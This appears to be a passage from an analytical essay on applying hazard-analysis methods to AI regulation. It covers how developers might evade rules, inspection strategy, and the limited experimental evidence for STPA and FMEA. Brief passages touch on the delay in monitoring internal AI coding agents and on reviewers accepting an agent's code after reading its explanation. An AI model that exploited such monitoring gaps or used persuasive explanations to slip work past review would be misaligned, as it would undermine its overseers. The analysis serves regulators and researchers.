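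Regulators usually commission the hazard analysis of their own procedures, so an employee may hesitate to list "the minister overrules us" as a cause of failure. An outside analyst can list it more easily but may not know that it happens.

### Disagreement about the losses

When the stakeholders in an STPA are opponents, they argue over which losses to list. A developer may want to include the theft of its technology and the cost of delays, while a safety campaigner may want to include only harm to the public.

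Carlucci and colleagues had to choose whose losses to count. They defined their six losses from the developer's point of view, including the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's own code. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. For example, what the developer counts as stolen property may be uncontrolled proliferation for society. They kept the narrower view because mixing company-level and society-level losses would have blurred the system's boundary and made the requirements too vague to use. That choice is reasonable for a study of a company, but a government that adopted such an analysis would also adopt the company's priorities.

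Voting does not necessarily settle the matter. Suppose three parties rank three losses from worst to least bad:

| | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Theft of the model | Long shutdown | Public misuse |
| Economics ministry | Long shutdown | Public misuse | Theft of the model |
| Safety regulator | Public misuse | Theft of the model | Long shutdown |

Two of the three consider theft worse than a shutdown, two consider a shutdown worse than misuse, and two consider misuse worse than theft. The majority preferences form a cycle, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide which loss ranks first.

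The parties can instead carry out separate analyses and compare the requirements. Some requirements will appear in all of them, such as secure storage for model weights, which protects the developer's property and keeps the model away from criminals. For the rest, the comparison shows who would benefit and who would be burdened. This takes several times as much work as a single analysis, and it cannot produce a single ranking, so a legislature still has to make the political choice.

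### An analysis that evaders can read

Publishing a hazard analysis can change the hazards. Brown and Cox imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. The attacker chooses the third instead, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, chooses whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. That ranking proves correct, but a random ranking would too, because the attacker is following it.

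Analysts of AI law face the same dilemma. In *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian classify the ways companies might reduce their duties under the EU AI Act. They call conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". A company might change its organisation or its technology to fall outside the Act, qualify for an exemption, or stay out of the categories that receive the closest scrutiny.

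The Act gives companies some room for this. For example, it does not apply to AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and a system in a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which the developer is the first to assess. A fault tree with "a company breaks the Act" as its top event would miss a company that redesigned its product to qualify, because that company would have broken no rule. The classification helps legislators find such gaps, but companies' lawyers can use it too. Large companies could probably have produced one themselves, so publication is likely to help regulators and smaller evaders most.

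Attack-defence trees are one way to include such responses. Barbara Kordy and colleagues introduced them in 2010, building on the attack trees that security engineers already used. The top of the tree is the evader's goal, and the branches are ways to achieve it. The analyst attaches a countermeasure to a branch, then the evader's response to it, and so on. For example, if the regulator requires cloud companies to identify their customers, a developer might rent computers through a shell company, and the regulator might then require checks on who owns the customer.

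These trees can include costs. An evader with a choice of branches takes the cheapest one, so an OR gate passes up the lowest cost instead of a combined probability. Suppose that dividing a training run costs a developer $5 million and training abroad costs $8 million. If a new rule raises the cost of dividing the run to $20 million, the developer will train abroad instead. The rule has then raised the cost of evasion by only $3 million, even though it raised the cost of dividing the run by $15 million.

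The trees grow quickly and contain only the moves somebody has thought of. Analysts can borrow moves from existing catalogues of hackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that these catalogues assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable.

Secrecy works poorly against large developers, because they can learn the detection rates from experience and from former officials. It also keeps out critics who might find mistakes, and it gives companies less reason to trust the regulator. DHS took this approach with its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which it originally classified as secret and declassified only in part for the Research Council's report.

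It is safer for the regulator to choose a plan that still works after evaders have read it. The regulator can publish that it detects 70 per cent of each type of evasion, since a developer gains nothing from knowing this. Publishing the rate may also deter evasion. If a caught developer loses as much as a successful one gains, evaders break even on average when 50 per cent of evasions escape detection, and lose on average when only 30 per cent do.

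Brown and Cox go further and suggest that better-informed attackers can be less dangerous, but their own example does not support this. An attacker who can discover whether each of two plans, A and B, will work calls off the attack 28 per cent of the time, and they conclude that the defender's risk is then lowest. But the attacker abandons only attacks that would have failed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an attacker who can do no research. Information can deter evaders by convincing them that every option is poor, but it helps them if it shows which option is good.

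The regulator can announce how often inspections will happen but keep the dates secret. The draft AI treaty limits inspections to 20 a year, so a state that has had its twentieth by October knows it can start a secret run without another inspection before January. Inspectors could prevent this by holding some visits back until December, but they would then have fewer to use when a real clue arrived in spring.

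### Does STPA avoid the problem?

Supporters of STPA could reply, with some force, that it uses no probabilities and so gives evaders no estimate to exploit. An STPA team studying the hidden training run would keep both evasions on its list even if developers had rarely trained abroad, and it would not advise the regulator to move inspectors away from foreign runs for that reason.

The team would then write two requirements, one for the regulator to detect each kind of evasion. But the regulator has too few inspectors to detect both reliably. It could detect 90 per cent of one kind and 50 per cent of the other, or 70 per cent of each, and the requirements give it no basis for choosing. To choose, it needs some view of what developers know and want.

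STPA also stops once the team has found a remedy. Before the Volkswagen scandal, a team could have listed the possibility that a carmaker reduces its emission controls outside the test. An obvious remedy would be to make the company correct its software, which Volkswagen falsely claimed to be doing in 2014. The team would have anticipated that deception only if it had treated the remedy as a new control action and asked how a dishonest company would carry it out.

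William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced a security version, STPA-Sec, in 2013. They argued that security specialists spend too much effort predicting particular threats and should start from the losses, as STPA does. The analyst follows the usual steps but includes deliberate acts among the causes in the scenarios. If the AI Office fails to restrict a dangerous model, the reason might be a lost report, an honest mistake in the report, or a developer that sent only its favourable results. To guard against selective reporting, the analyst might require the office to obtain the full test records from the outside laboratory. Because it considers deliberate acts, STPA-Sec is better suited to a dishonest developer than functional resonance analysis, which assumes good faith.

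The extra scenarios make the analysis longer because the team has to consider that each piece of feedback could be false, as well as missing or late. After applying STPA-Sec to the battery system of a hybrid car, Christoph Schmittner and colleagues reported several limitations in 2016 and added their own guidance for finding security scenarios. Like ordinary STPA, STPA-Sec does not estimate which deception a party will choose.

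Combining the methods would address part of this. A leader-follower game needs a list of possible moves, which STPA-Sec can supply, and the team can use the game to estimate which move would benefit a company most under a proposed rule. The team would have to repeat both steps whenever the rule changed, because a new rule may make a new evasion worthwhile. Companies can use that delay, as Nvidia did with its adapted chips.

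## Do the methods find anything that expert critics would miss?

A hazard analysis takes skilled analysts many hours, and a regulator has to repeat it whenever the rules change. The analysts could instead read the rules and write down what worries them. The analysis is worth the extra time only if it finds hazards that this simpler approach would miss.

A method adds insight only if it finds real and important hazards that comparable people would miss without it in the same amount of time. A fair test would give one draft law to several teams of equal experience. Half the teams would learn a method and apply it. The others would criticise the draft however they liked, with extra time equal to the hours the first teams spent on training. Judges would then decide which hazards mattered, without knowing which team had written which list. The nearest studies come from engineering and hospitals,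 and each lacks part of this design.

### Comparing one method with another

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Most were taking master's degrees, and few had much experience of safety analysis. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it, and each group then wrote a joint list of software safety requirements.

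| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Share of all requirements found per hour | 16% | 21% | 23% |

STPA produced the most requirements, and the differences between the methods were statistically significant, though based on only nine lists. For the first row, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent record of the requirements each system needed, so they divided the length of each list by the combined total for all three methods. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which would happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. These figures therefore measure how long each list was compared with the others, and are a poor guide to how much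 of the danger it covered. The second row may favour STPA slightly, because the researchers took some of their types from Leveson's book.

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA needs less time than the older methods, but here it took the longest. The last row, calculated from the others, shows that STPA's lead over FMEA falls from more than a third to about a tenth after allowing for time. Experienced analysts might be faster. The students also used nearly all the two hours allowed for STPA, so they may have had more to add.

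Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. They applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system and reported results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Analysts who knew the STPA results could have looked for the same hazards again, which would make the methods seem more alike than they are.

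The order of the analyses also matters in comparisons that favour STPA, because an analyst who starts where another has finished will usually find more. When Leveson applied STPA to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 2004, she judged the result more complete than a high-quality fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration. She and several colleagues later reworked an aircraft wheel-brake example from ARP 4761, an industry guideline on safety assessment, and reported hazards that the guideline's process had left out. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), an online discussion among safety engineers, one participant accepts that reworking an example is a standard way to compare methods and that aviation needs better methods, but is wary of generalising from the result. Guideline writers choose examples to teach a procedure,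 and they have little reason to list every hazard.

*A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) avoided this problem by using two independent teams. Each team applied a different method to the same autonomous ship design, and the study recommended combining the methods. Comparisons like these can help an engineer choose between methods, but none of them included a group that worked without a method.

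### How much two teams differ

A comparison with unaided critics would also have to allow for differences between people. In 2009, staff at two hospitals in the same English health trust carried out separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the work into five similar main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their scores differed too, so the two hospitals would have set different priorities.

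Each team therefore found 33 failures that the other missed, although both used FMEA. If a team using a method found 33 hazards that a team of critics missed, the difference might be due to either the people or the method. An experiment with only one team on each side could not show which.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five members of staff used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for health care. Another five, from matching professions, used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The SWIFT workshop produced 61 risks in two hours. The HFMEA workshop produced 72 but took six hours, partly because the staff also rated the risks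 and decided which ones needed further analysis. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group considered most serious, five partly matched risks on the SWIFT list and none fully matched.

If partial matches count as half, each list contained about a third of the risks on the other. The two antibiotic teams also had about a third of their failures in common, even though they used the same method. The settings and matching rules differed, but the similar overlap suggests that changing the method may matter no more than changing the people.

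Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In a simplified form, the calculation is:

total ≈ first list × second list ÷ risks on both lists

With about 23 shared risks, the formula gives a total of 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or about 190. The two workshops together had found about 110, so about 80 would remain unfound. For the antibiotic teams, the same calculation gives about 147 failures, and they had found 83. The true totals are probably higher, because the formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If both groups notice the obvious risks, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

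### Comparing a method with what people already knew

The warfarin service had other evidence about its risks: incident investigations, staff interviews, and minutes of a board that discussed safety. These sources pointed to communication with family doctors and other health services as a major problem, but it hardly appeared on either workshop's list. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, then dropped the subject because it did not fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although staff at the clinics take blood.

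Potts and colleagues blame the diagram that both workshops followed, which covered only tasks under the service's direct control. The licensing worksheet similarly left out model theft because it followed the functions of a single office. The workshops did list many risks absent from the earlier records. However, only the participants judged whether these risks were realistic, and a workshop lasting a few hours is hard to compare with records built up over a much longer period.

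Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the two antibiotic analyses against 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the nine they had not foreseen were doses that patients never received. Incident records are incomplete. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, reporting systems picked up only about 6 per cent of the harmful events found by a review of patients' notes. The records can therefore reveal failures that the teams missed, but a failure on the teams' lists may be real even if no one reported it.

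Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 people they had invited to join the analyses but who had not taken part. Three senior doctors replied. One named important failures that both teams, with 14 members in total, had missed in their analyses, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's age and weight. However, the doctor was responding to the finished lists, so the reply does not show what he or she would have listed without them.

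The pilot study at Google, which Mylius takes from a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas, is more favourable to the methods. Two engineers working part-time found defects that Google's usual engineering reviews had evidently missed and that were linked to at least four major incidents. But if part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one engineer's work, which nobody usually sets aside to look for defects. Two good engineers with that much time and no method might have found the same ones.

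The aviation authorities' review of STPA came closer to a fair test because the participants did not know which flaws had emerged in service, but it had no comparison group searching for those flaws without STPA. Researchers could adapt its design to governance by giving teams the founding documents of an obscure past regulator, with the names removed, and seeing which of its later failures they predicted. Famous cases such as Ontario's water and Vioxx would not work, because most participants would know what went wrong, and public critics had already made many of the MIT group's points before it analysed those cases.

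### The AI findings by the same standard

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a second team to analyse the same case without STPA.

In a June 2026 study of an imaginary AI company, Carlucci and colleagues compare their results with what tests of the model alone would reveal. Such tests would surely not have produced their findings, since no test of a model can show who in the company has the authority to switch it off. But experts who criticise AI governance don't rely on model tests either. They read many of the same safety frameworks and laws that Carlucci and colleagues used.

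The researchers expect other analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and list different hazards, and they present their results as one defensible application of each method. They think the methods make an analyst's judgements easier to inspect but do not remove them. The hospital studies suggest that the differences between analysts could be large.

The methods' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the language models the researchers used. For the STPA, a model proposed accident scenarios and helped the researchers read their description of the company and check findings against other sources. For the functional resonance analysis, it suggested patterns and helped find connections between activities. If the model suggested a pattern, the method may have contributed little to finding it. A simple check would be to give the same model the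 same documents, ask what could go wrong, and see which findings appear without any method.

Several of the study's main ideas had appeared before. One finding is that public documents do not name anyone who can pause a model already in use. In 2023, Jonas Schuett observed that it is not always clear who is responsible for managing AI risks, and proposed dividing up the work using a scheme from other industries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to assign roles and responsibilities for their safety commitments. An expert who checked the published frameworks against that promise could have noticed this omission without any special method.

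Public information also supported the warning that a safety team might stop an agent too late. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that its system for monitoring internal coding agents took 30 minutes to review what they had done. Anyone who had read that report and knew how quickly agents work could have raised the same concern.

The idea that safeguards weaken together is much older. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that layers of defence tend to degrade systematically when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. The finding that reviewers tend to accept an agent's code after reading its explanation also has a precedent. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

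These precedents cover the general ideas, but Carlucci and colleagues turned them into specific, checkable gaps, such as the lack of an owner for the quarterly risk summaries. Few critics writing an essay would go through so many duties one by one. We won't know whether any of those gaps is both important and new until critics with the same documents and time have tried to find them.

### What the structure adds

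An STPA table shows empty cells and duties with no one listed as responsible, so other people can check its coverage. This is harder with an essay, which seldom reveals the possibilities its author considered and dismissed. The antibiotic study gives this argument some support. Its two teams mapped the same main steps that a researcher recorded after following pharmacists around the wards for two weeks. The teams agreed far more about the map than about the failures they attached to it.

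A structured analysis can also make mistakes easier to trace. For example, Carlucci and colleagues overstate the lack of anyone able to reduce deployment, and their own table shows the error. But this is one example, and none of the experiments measured whether people catch more errors in a hazard analysis than in an essay.

Supporters also expect the methods to draw attention to mundane failures, which critics may overlook in favour of dramatic ones. Some evidence supports this. The SWIFT group listed a failure to enter an appointment in the administration system, and the analysis of the AI company found a quarterly report that had no owner. But the antibiotic teams overlooked missed doses, a mundane failure that accounted for seven of the 22 incidents.

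Some of the benefit may come from the meeting rather than the method. Shebl, Franklin and colleagues, in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, interviewed 21 people who led medicines teams in British hospitals. The interviewees valued the structure and teamwork of FMEA, but the time it took and doubts about its validity limited its use. After the warfarin workshops, four of the five HFMEA participants said that their understanding of the risks had changed, compared with one of the five SWIFT participants, but the HFMEA group had also talked for three times as long. In their paper on the antibiotic analyses, Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams could keep the discussion of failures without scoring each one.

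### What the methods cost and what they can hide

Effort is the objection with the most straightforward evidence. Ashley, Armitage and Neary (2010), in *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care*, advise hospitals to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow subject. A team of eight would therefore spend 80 to 120 staff hours before fixing anything. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, question whether the evidence for FMEA justifies its wide use in health care. Nine of the ten participants in the warfarin workshops nevertheless thought that the process needed more time.

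There is also good evidence that finished analyses are incomplete. Thomas reproduces a fault tree for new airspace procedures that includes air traffic controllers checking the speed difference between two aircraft incorrectly, but omits them not checking it at all. He adds that fault tree analysis has no rule for when to stop, so analysts often stop where the causes become complicated, which may be where the most important ones are.

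An incomplete list does the most harm when someone treats it as complete. Potts and colleagues warn that the orderly structure of these methods may lead people to trust the results too much. Their study provides better evidence that the lists have gaps than that people trust them too much, because it did not test how managers respond to a finished worksheet.

The evidence is mixed on the criticism that hazard methods overlook politics. The MIT group's model of drug regulation included the fees that companies pay to the regulator, so an analyst can show political pressure in a diagram. But a format makes some subjects easier to leave out, as happened when the HFMEA group set aside patients' understanding. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the company, which excluded its competitors and the government. A full account of why a company might not want to pause a model would have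 to include pressure from both. Journalists were already writing about those pressures in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

An organisation can also use a hazard analysis to justify a decision it has already made. For example, by 2005 BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The safety case was a structured argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work became a paperwork exercise as a result. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified.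 Haddon-Cave believed that a careful analysis would have revealed the design flaws behind the fire.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call this kind of problem "probative blindness", meaning that safety work increases people's confidence without adding to their knowledge. One inquiry cannot show how common it is, and the experiments with students and hospital staff could not have detected it, because none of the participants had a product to defend, as AI developers do. If a company starts its hazard analysis a week before a planned release, everyone involved knows that finding a serious hazard means postponing the release.
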